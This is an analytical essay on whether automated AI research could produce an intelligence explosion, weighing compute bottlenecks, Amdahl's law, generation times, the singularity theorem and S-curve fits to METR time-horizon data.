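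Economic estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. A smarter researcher might choose better experiments and learn more from the same chips. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its median one. The median answer was six times, which is above the formula's ceiling of 5.7 for infinite labour at ρ = −0.4. Either the guess is too high or the formula leaves out something important about talent.

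Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Even so, under the AI Futures Project's median settings, better research taste alone would not keep progress accelerating.

### Whether experiments get cheaper

Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, not computing power itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs to the formula then double, so research speed doubles whatever the value of ρ. With the earlier values of λ and β, the growth exponent would be 1.35 even at ρ = −1, so the ceiling would disappear.

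Sceptics can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, such as those using 1% of a company's computing power. Better software doesn't increase the number of these experiments, because companies use it to make their best models more capable, and the experiments have to scale up with them.

Davidson replies that over the past ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a partial one, because research staff grew enormously over the same period and progress might have been faster with more large experiments.

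Researchers may also be able to learn what they need from small models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested this by separating advances that help at any scale from those that depend on large amounts of computing power. The scale-independent advances measurably improved small language models, while the benefits of the scale-dependent ones emerged only as scale increased. According to the paper, the scale-dependent advances have often brought the largest gains in capability.

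The advantage of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, over an older design, the LSTM, grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that compared the two. With about 10^15 operations of training, the Transformer was as good as an LSTM trained with 6 times the computing power. At 10^17 operations the gain was 28-fold, and by extrapolation it was about 91-fold at the scale of the original 2017 model. A small experiment would have picked the right design but greatly underestimated its value. Researchers could easily overlook an advance whose benefit at small scale is only a few percent.

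Scale-dependence also distorts estimates of the returns to research, r. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so software efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. But part of that gain comes from running the 2026 algorithms at a larger scale. If the company had trained a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5×10^25 to match it, a 2.5-fold gain.

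Davidson considers this bias small, partly because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, which gives computing power little time to grow between measurements. But in the invented example, the correction lowers r by about a quarter. A correction that large would reduce Davidson and Houlden's median estimate from 1.2 to 0.9, changing it from mild acceleration to mild slowdown. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures needed to determine the size of the effect.

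### How low the ceiling could be

Davidson also argues that the economists' ceilings are too low, finding a maximum below ten times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. With unlimited superintelligent researchers, a company could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of its software. A factory that makes washing machines has far less room for such improvements. Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, but accepts that a sceptic could simply insist that the maximum speed is low.

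The best available guesses don't resolve this. Davidson and Houlden consider a fully automated company with 900 times as much research labour as before. With equal weights, the formula gives a 30-fold speed-up at ρ = 0, a tenfold one at ρ = −0.2 and a fivefold one at ρ = −0.4. Their survey of AI researchers implied a speed-up of about tenfold for software, which fits ρ = −0.2. But that result fits ρ = 0 nearly as well if researchers duplicate much of one another's work, since a λ of 0.6 reduces the 30-fold speed-up to eightfold.

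Computing power might also limit only some kinds of research. The formula assumes that research can go only as fast as its most constrained part allows, but Davidson points out that AI researchers need just one successful route to better AI. They might improve the software tools around a model, or have models generate training data for their successors. This argument works only if at least one route needs few large experiments and can improve AI far enough. The findings on scale-dependent algorithms make it less certain that such a route exists.

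The Forethought note's overall estimate is a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Davidson expects a ρ between −0.2 and 0 to make little difference until research labour has grown by several factors of ten. That seems too optimistic, because 1,000 times the labour makes research 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2, and with Davidson and Houlden's median returns the acceleration ends well before labour has grown that much. If returns were higher, with r starting at 2.4 instead of 1.2, labour could grow about 800-fold at ρ = −0.2 before progress began to slow.

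### Whitfill and Wu's estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the figures from manufacturing with an estimate from AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year between 2014 and 2024 at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy many more chips per employee. A company that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula implies

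ln(C/H) = σ·ln(wage/price of computing power) + constant

where C is research computing power and H is the number of staff. The slope of this line is the elasticity of substitution.

In the version that uses computing power directly, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). This implies a ρ of about 0.6, so labour could replace computing power and there would be no ceiling. The other version replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses for training. This gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

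Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power, and this trend has two possible explanations. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, so companies seem to have been replacing labor with it. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that companies spent more on experiments because they couldn't do without them.

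Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Data or method | σ, computing power | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it. It implies a ρ of about −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of roughly 330 times today's speed. Its standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could also be 1. The evidence for easy substitution therefore depends on how the paper calculates the price of computing power.

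The data on near-frontier experiments are weaker still. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the estimate depends only on whether companies with a given amount of training compute had fewer staff when wages were relatively high.

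There is one statistical reason to prefer the version with near-frontier experiments. If computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not change the estimate, but doing so changes the estimate enormously. The constant ratio also weakens this test, because the research figures are the training figures divided by three.

Other parts of the data are also rough. The staff counts include people outside research, and many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The model treats all researchers as equally skilled, so it can't test Davidson's argument about smarter researchers. Better records would help more than further analysis of these 27 observations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how it divides its computing power, which is one of the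 figures Whitfill and Wu had to guess.

### What Anthropic said in late 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in AI capability in recent years (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had overestimated the computing power used to train Claude, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure covers later training stages as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply there that the largest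 models, such as Mythos, may have used more, since the claim is only about "most" models.

These statements are compatible, because a company can find better algorithms by running many experiments and then need relatively little computing power for the final training run. Smaller training runs also mean that a given stock of chips can support more near-frontier experiments, which makes a software explosion slightly more plausible. But like other historical data, the statements don't show how fast algorithms would improve on fixed hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also points out that much of what people call "algorithmic progress" may come from better data.

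McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. Companies would still have good reason to buy more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI makes labour four times as productive, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast on the same chips, and four times as fast if the company also quadruples its research computing power.

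Greenblatt's formula also suggests how much research would slow if a company gave it less computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies limit research on new capabilities to 15% of their computing power. For a company that starts at 64%, as in the paper's example, the formula implies that research would run at about half its former speed if labour stayed the same. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

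### How fast hardware can grow

In practice, computing power keeps growing. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year. The world's stock of AI chips has grown an estimated 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than Anthropic's spending.

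A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the company takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together had less than half of the world's total. If their share was close to half, taking all the rest would only about double what they had. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip.

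Money will also become a constraint. Anthropic's spending is now close to $40 billion a year, and three more years of fourfold growth would raise it to over $2.5 trillion. Patel expects the whole industry to invest more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade, so a single company could hardly keep quadrupling its spending much longer than that.

In the production function, the ceiling on research speed rises in proportion to computing power. If the supply of computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, a ceiling of 32 times today's speed rises to 58 times after six months and to more than 1,000 times after three years. Computing power therefore limits a takeoff that lasts months much more tightly than one that lasts years. If ρ is negative, software progress in the longer takeoff would eventually become exponential, at a rate that depends on how fast companies can add chips.

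## Slow steps and the time each round of improvement takes

Even a company with unlimited chips would have to wait for any step in AI research that it could not speed up. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of such steps on the whole. If a share f of the work goes s times faster and the rest keeps its old pace, then

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 days and AI can speed up 90 days of the work. If AI does that part 20 times faster, it takes 4.5 days and the rest still takes 10, so the whole job takes 14.5 days and is about 6.9 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 10 days, so it could never be more than ten times faster. Once AI's part is 20 times faster, shortening the slow part helps more than speeding up AI's part further. Cutting the slow part from 10 days to 5 would make the whole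 job about 10.5 times faster than it was originally.

### The case against very large speed-ups

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies Amdahl's law to the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecasters estimated that the last step, from AI vastly better than any human at AI research to AI much better than any human at everything, would take 95 years without AI help or extra computing power. They expected AI to be speeding up research 250-fold at the start of that step and 2,000-fold at the end. A 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if less than 0.05% of the work continues at its old pace. If 1% of the 95 years' work were not sped up, that part alone would take more than 11 months. According to the essay, some tasks will probably resist automation for longer than others, including cleaning data, designing evaluations and testing for safety.

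In the discussion below the essay, its author accepted that the objection rested largely on a misunderstanding of the milestones. The forecasters' "superhuman AI researcher" is supposed to be good at practically every part of the job, so few slow tasks would be left. The forecasters also argue that AI could avoid slow work. Amdahl's law takes the list of tasks as fixed, but a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up at all, much better choices could still more than double the pace of progress. This reply is good for experiments but weaker for steps that every new model needs, such as a final training run or a safety test.

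Anthropic has already run into a mild form of this problem. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how human code review became a new bottleneck as staff merged more code.

### What eight times as much code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa asked what this implies for researchers' total output, since they also plan experiments, read results and talk to colleagues.

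Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that AI doesn't speed up anything else, that new code is as good and as concise as old code, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, output is then the square root of code multiplied by the square root of other work, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.83, times the output.

If research needed coding and other work in strictly fixed proportions, code output could not have risen eightfold. Even if coding, which was half the job, took no time at all, researchers would have only twice as much time for the other half, so the output of each could at most double. Either the proportions are flexible or much of the extra code is worth little.

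Kwa tried different degrees of flexibility and found that they hardly change total output. With little flexibility, researchers would move their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise would require AI to make coding about 23 times as fast. With a lot, they would spend most of their time coding, and a speed-up of about five times would be enough. Total output is similar in both cases partly because of a mathematical coincidence that holds for rises of around eightfold. The assumptions about the code itself matter more.

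| Assumption | Rise in researchers' output |
|---|---|
| All code equally valuable | 2.83-fold |
| The same, with more or less flexibility | 2.75- to 2.91-fold |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 2.33- to 2.66-fold |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be | 1.84- to 2.08-fold |
| Only 2.5 times as much useful code | 1.6-fold |

The figure of 1.83 comes from a METR trial in early 2025, in which developers wrote more code per task when they could use AI. The figure is very uncertain, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57, and the models in that trial are long out of date.

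The last row applies Kwa's basic formula to an objection from a colleague, Nate Rush. Rush guessed that AI-written code might be 1.5 times as long for the same functionality and that about half of it might have very little value, in which case, he said, the argument fails. Rush agreed that a doubling of researchers' output was plausible but objected to inferring so much from one measure. Anthropic also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

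Kwa still concluded that AI coding agents had probably more than doubled researchers' output, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as productive at other tasks, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Because research also needs computing power, Kwa used Greenblatt's formula to convert the 2.83-fold increase in output into a 1.77-fold speed-up of research as a whole. Researchers' output would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the overall pace.

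A figure above 2 is a reasonable reading of the data, but it could easily be wrong because it depends on how much of the new code anyone needed. Anthropic could check this by having engineers grade a random sample of old and new code for usefulness.

### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

Amdahl's law describes a single job, but in a feedback loop the slow steps recur in every round, because each new AI must be finished before it can help build its successor. The generation time is the length of one full round of AI improving AI.

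An early model of such a loop comes from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, retells it in a simple form. Suppose AI does the research that makes computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

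2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, which here becomes infinite after four years.

Solomonoff's own version was more gradual. The cost of computing fell at a rate proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting AI as well as humans. It halved every four years at first, and every two years once AI research capacity equaled human capacity. If a year's spending at the initial prices bought as much AI capacity as the whole human community, the infinity came in under five years. With a tenth of that spending it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth more than 21. Solomonoff didn't expect the infinity itself, but thought it very likely that the research community would become 100 times as large within the 11 years.

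Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a new chip or model always takes that long to make. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but each later one also takes three months. Ten doublings then take 5.25 years, and capability never becomes infinite.

| Shortest possible round | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Growth once rounds stop shrinking |
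|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | infinite after 4 years |
| 1 month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years | 4,096-fold a year |
| 3 months | 5.25 years | 7.75 years | 16-fold a year |
| 6 months | 7 years | 12 years | 4-fold a year |

If each doubling takes at least one month, capability no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but the tenth doubling is delayed by less than four months. A six-month minimum delays it by three years.

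The roboticist Hans Moravec examined how strong the feedback between knowledge and computer speed must be for speed to become infinite in finite time. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. Speed then grows exponentially if humans add knowledge at a steady pace, but becomes infinite at a finite date if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed. Moravec considered the fixed-factor assumption too optimistic, because new ideas often replace old ones instead of adding to them. Speed still became infinite when it rose only with the square of knowledge, but it grew exponentially when it was simply proportional to knowledge. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then showed that any growth exponent above 1 is enough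 to produce an infinity.

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) compares growth models that produce infinities to theories of gravity, which physicists trust except where their equations do the same. A growth model can likewise be plausible if it fits the past and present, even if something such as a minimum time for each round of improvement stops it from fitting later.

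### The singularity theorem

The growth equation assumes that every tiny gain in capability feeds back immediately. Ord replaces this assumption with separate rounds, each of which takes some time and adds some capability. If every round takes the same time, feedback cannot produce a singularity, however strong it is.

For example, suppose capability A starts at 2 and each round of improvement adds A². If each round takes one unit of time, capability goes 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at every date. If improvement is continuous instead, the same rule becomes dA/dt = A², and capability becomes infinite after half a unit of time.

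Ord's singularity theorem states exactly when rounds do lead to infinity. Both of these conditions must hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total.
- Capability grows past every limit if the rounds continue for ever.

If the lengths of the rounds have no finite total, only a limited number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. Capability also stays finite if it has a limit that it never passes, however many rounds there are. But if the lengths have a finite total and capability has no limit, infinitely many rounds finish before some date, and together they carry capability past every finite level by then.

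Rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter while their total time grows without limit. If they last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, ten rounds take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. If they last 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, as in the retelling of Solomonoff's model, the total never exceeds 2 years.

If AI improves in separate rounds, growth is super-exponential whenever the percentage gain per round keeps rising, even if the rounds never get shorter. A singularity also requires the length of each round to shrink toward zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely because any real improvement takes some time. A strong feedback loop would therefore, by default, produce super-exponential growth without a singularity, a combination that the simple growth equation rules out.

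A takeoff can be fast even without a singularity, the point at which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is its current level. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, but adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second loop has a singularity, after about 100 years. But starting from a capability of 1, the first loop reaches a number more than 600 digits long in four rounds, which take about two years, while the second needs more than nine years to reach 11. For the time between human-level and superhuman AI, the length of the next few rounds and the gain from each matter far more than whether there is eventually a singularity.

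The theorem also gives a reason to measure generation time separately from doubling time. If a company released a model every three months and each release multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time would fall towards zero while the generation time stayed at three months. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check.

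### How long real rounds take

An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) in seconds. Designing a better pretraining process takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, could take decades.

The fastest improvement loops probably can't sustain a takeoff by themselves. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may improve for a while, but the underlying model stays the same, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. Further progress would then have to wait for a round of training, and perhaps eventually for new hardware.

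If better software makes training ten times as efficient, a company can repeat a 100-day run in ten days, or train for 100 days again and get a more capable model. So far, companies have tended to make their runs longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and suggests that runs could stop getting longer around 2027.

Davidson and Houlden found that retraining barely changed their simulation's results. Davidson got a larger effect in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by assuming that training runs were still long when the explosion began. With initial runs of 100 days, the explosion took about three times as long as without retraining, and lasted more than ten months unless other assumptions were extreme. With initial runs of 30 days, it took about twice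 as long and lasted more than seven months. Retraining didn't prevent the explosion in either case, but it made one lasting only weeks very unlikely.

Getting training data could also lengthen each round. Companies now get much of their best data from human experts, who will have less to teach once AI is better than they are. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that AI will then have to produce better data than any that exists, and that this would slow an explosion but not stop it.

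Extra researchers don't necessarily make a round shorter. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again with what they have learned. AI experiments have the same problem, since many of the calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner.

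The Jones model leaves this out. It allows for duplicated work, but every doubling of researchers still speeds up progress by the same factor. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell finds it implausible that this continues without limit, and adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise the ceiling, and the outcome depends on how fast they do so:

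- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the amount of research labour, it makes no difference.
- If it rises more slowly than research labour but faster than the technology itself improves, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make progress faster but not ever faster.

Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than humans, because copies start with the same knowledge and can share complete records of their experiments. Trammell therefore thinks the ceiling could jump when AIs take over the research. But identical copies also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find out when extra agents stop helping. Repeating this with better coordination tools would show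 how quickly the ceiling can rise.

### From human speed to machine speed

If rounds can get much shorter but not infinitely short, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases:

1. Humans do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
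4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

The third phase is exponential only if each round improves capability by about the same percentage. Ord finds this quite plausible but gives no measurements for it. If the gains per round shrank as ideas got harder to find, growth in this phase would be slower than exponential.

The sequence makes it risky to extrapolate from the second phase. Growth rates climb quickly while the rounds are getting shorter, and a forecaster who fits a hyperbola to this phase will predict a singularity. Ord notes that growth rates should start to climb more slowly before the phase ends, which would be an early sign that the rounds were nearing their minimum length.

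Once growth has reached machine speed, the length of the rest of the takeoff depends on how long each round takes and how much it increases capability. If each round takes three months and doubles capability, ten doublings take 30 months. If each three-month round quadruples capability, they take 15 months. If each round takes one month and doubles capability, they take ten months.

Even without a super-exponential phase, the tenfold linear speed-up that Ord considers dangerous would probably leave safety research, companies' deliberation and society's responses further behind. It would also widen the gap between a leading company and a rival a few months behind it. Under Amdahl's law, progress could be almost ten times faster even if a tenth of the work stayed at human speed. On the exponential path in the earlier worked example, where each doubling takes six months, a tenfold speed-up would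 cut the time for ten doublings from five years to six months.

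## Where growth could level off

Even growth at machine speed would eventually run into some limit. The simplest equation for growth under a ceiling is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = k·A·(1 − A/K)

A is capability, k is the rate constant and K is the ceiling. While A is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

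A(t) = K/(1 + (K/A₀ − 1)·e^(−kt))

where A₀ is the starting level. The table follows the curve upwards and compares it with an exponential that has the same k.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Percentage growth rate, compared with the exponential | Growth exponent at that point | Next doubling | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.99 | takes 1.5% longer | 6.6 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.95 | takes 8% longer | 4.3 |
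| 10% | 90% | 0.89 | takes 17% longer | 3.3 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.67 | takes 58% longer | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | never quite finishes | 1 |

When capability on a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, but just over three doublings remain. Monthly gains keep increasing until capability reaches half the ceiling, the inflection point, and then shrink.

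### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

Suppose capability follows a logistic curve, starting at 1 and at first doubling every six months. After three years it reaches 60 if the ceiling is 1,000, and 64 if the ceiling is 100,000. After six years the figures are 804 and 3,935. The 6% difference at three years is far too small to detect in AI data. For Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the top of the 95% interval is 12 times the bottom. METR warns that with data from only the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

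The growth rate also gives little warning of a plateau. METR's switch to a larger set of tasks raised its estimates of recent growth rates by more than a fifth, so a real slowdown of a fifth could easily be mistaken for an effect of changing the test. On the logistic curve, growth has slowed by a fifth when capability reaches a fifth of its ceiling. If the initial doubling time was 3.6 months, capability reaches half the ceiling about seven months later.

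Early data can set a minimum for the ceiling only if we know the shape of the curve. If the proportional growth rate has fallen by less than a tenth, a logistic curve's ceiling must be at least ten times the current level. But if the growth rate is proportional to 1 − (A/K)³, where A is the current level and K is the ceiling, the limit takes hold later and more abruptly, and the ceiling could be little more than twice the current level.

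### Plateaus that end when a new method arrives

One method can reach a ceiling while AI as a whole keeps improving. For example, a model's answers improve when it uses more computing power to produce them, but Genewein and colleagues note that with today's models this gain levels off fairly quickly. With a better model, extra computing power starts to help again. A permanent ceiling would limit AI whatever method researchers tried.

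A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. Suppose each new method multiplies capability eightfold before it runs out, and one arrives every year. Capability is 8 times its starting level after one year, 64 times after two and 512 times after three, which is exponential growth with small waves in it. A two-year wait for the next method would appear as a two-year plateau. If AI research kept shortening the waits, growth would be super-exponential even though each method had a ceiling.

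This works easily because the gains multiply, and each method only has to multiply the total by the same factor as the last. If the gains were added instead, then for the same growth the first method would contribute 7, the second 56 and the third 448.

In practice, AI progress may consist of many small S-curves rather than a few large ones. Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady rise in algorithmic efficiency mostly to many incremental changes and less to a few breakthroughs such as the Transformer. That makes a long stall less likely, because progress does not depend on the timing of any single discovery.

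### The S-curves fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a plateau fits METR's time horizons about as well as continued exponential growth does. They used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025).

They first fitted one S-curve to all the horizons. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. They then split capability into two parts:

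h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its step-by-step reasoning, which is zero for models that do not reason this way. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Both b and r follow S-curves over time, with estimated inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

On this account, the capability of base models levelled off once making them bigger became too expensive. Reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024, then kept overall capability rising. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until early July 2026, then flattens unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

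Ge and colleagues also prove that when several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together, their product grows exponentially at first, while all of them are rising. The growth rate then falls as each curve levels off, and reaches zero after the last one. A fixed set of methods therefore gives slowing growth, and lasting exponential growth requires new methods to replace the exhausted ones.

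The single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 204 for the two-part version and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that this comparison is unfair. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, the two-part version has more parameters, and Ge and colleagues tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it. In plain time, a 10% miss on a two-hour horizon adds 3,600 times as much squared error as a 10% miss on a two-minute horizon, so the single curve mostly describes the last few models.

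The date of an inflection also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a bend in a chart of task length doesn't necessarily reflect a change in how fast ability is growing.

Later models soon passed the single curve's ceiling. A logistic curve levels off at twice the height of its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on METR's larger set of tasks, which would put the ceiling at about seven hours. Claude Mythos Preview had passed that by March 2026, since even the lower end of the interval for its horizon was 8.5 hours.

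The two-part forecast held up longer but also looks too low. If GPT-5's horizon had grown at METR's long-run rate until June 2026 and then doubled once more, roughly the most the reasoning curve allows, it would have levelled off at about 13 hours, or 21 hours on the larger set. Faisal reports that the best models had reached about a working week by November.

The idea behind the forecast is still viable, because Ge and colleagues always allowed for new breakthroughs. They wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too. But a model that can add another S-curve whenever capability keeps rising can fit any result. To predict a plateau, it would need a way to estimate when the next method will arrive. The curve that fit past data most closely was also the first to fail, so a close fit does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

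### Limits of intelligence itself

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind list seven frictions between human-level and superhuman AI:

- a shortage of training data
- demand for money and natural resources that grows too fast
- shortcomings of neural networks
- research that gets harder
- an "abstraction barrier", meaning that AI might be unable to form new concepts
- the difficulty of evaluating superhuman systems
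- deliberate slowdown

They find it hard to say which of these could stop progress for years and which would only slow it. Intelligence itself also has limits, which are separate from these seven. Some problems need so much computation that no machine could solve them exactly. Perfect chess, for example, would require searching through an impossibly large number of games.

Chess also shows that such a limit can lie far above human ability. Programs surpassed the best human players long ago without searching anywhere near every possible line of play, because good rules of thumb let them skip most of the search. In fields like this, AI would become superhuman long before it reached the limit.

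The ceiling on performance may be much closer to human level in tasks where chance or missing information decides the outcome. Nobody can simulate the weather precisely far ahead, so a superhuman forecaster might be only slightly better than a good human one at long range. AI could reach ceilings like this in many tasks while its general ability kept rising.

### Money, energy and chips

Genewein and colleagues' yearly growth factors for hardware, investment and algorithms allow a rough estimate of what a resource limit would do.

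| What stops growing | Growth of effective compute per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.25-fold | 3.5 |
| Computing power per dollar | 7.5-fold | 2.9 |
| Investment | 4.5-fold | 2.2 |
| Both | 3-fold | 1.6 |

Even if chips stopped improving and budgets stopped growing, effective compute would still grow at about half its current rate. This estimate is optimistic, since algorithms might improve more slowly without extra computing power for experiments. For effective compute to level off, software would also have to reach its limits. Davidson and Houlden put those limits 6 to 16 factors of ten away, a range that Davidson admits is poorly grounded.

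Energy in principle leaves a lot of room for growth. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. Nobody knows how close chips can come to the brain's efficiency. Another problem, Genewein and colleagues point out, is that chips can spend more time moving data than calculating as models grow, and adding more chips then brings diminishing returns unless engineers find new designs.

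These limits would probably start to constrain growth after AI reaches human level, since one developer's chips could already run millions of expert-level AIs if each copy needed about as much computing power as today's systems do. The limits could take effect earlier if more capable systems need far more computing power per copy.

### Neural networks

The limits of neural networks are a more likely cause of an early plateau. Developers now train a large network to predict human-made data, train it further on particular skills, and then stop updating it. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this approach is not enough even for human-level AI. Researchers are still looking for ways to let models keep learning after training, work with almost unlimited context and make reliable decisions in changing situations.

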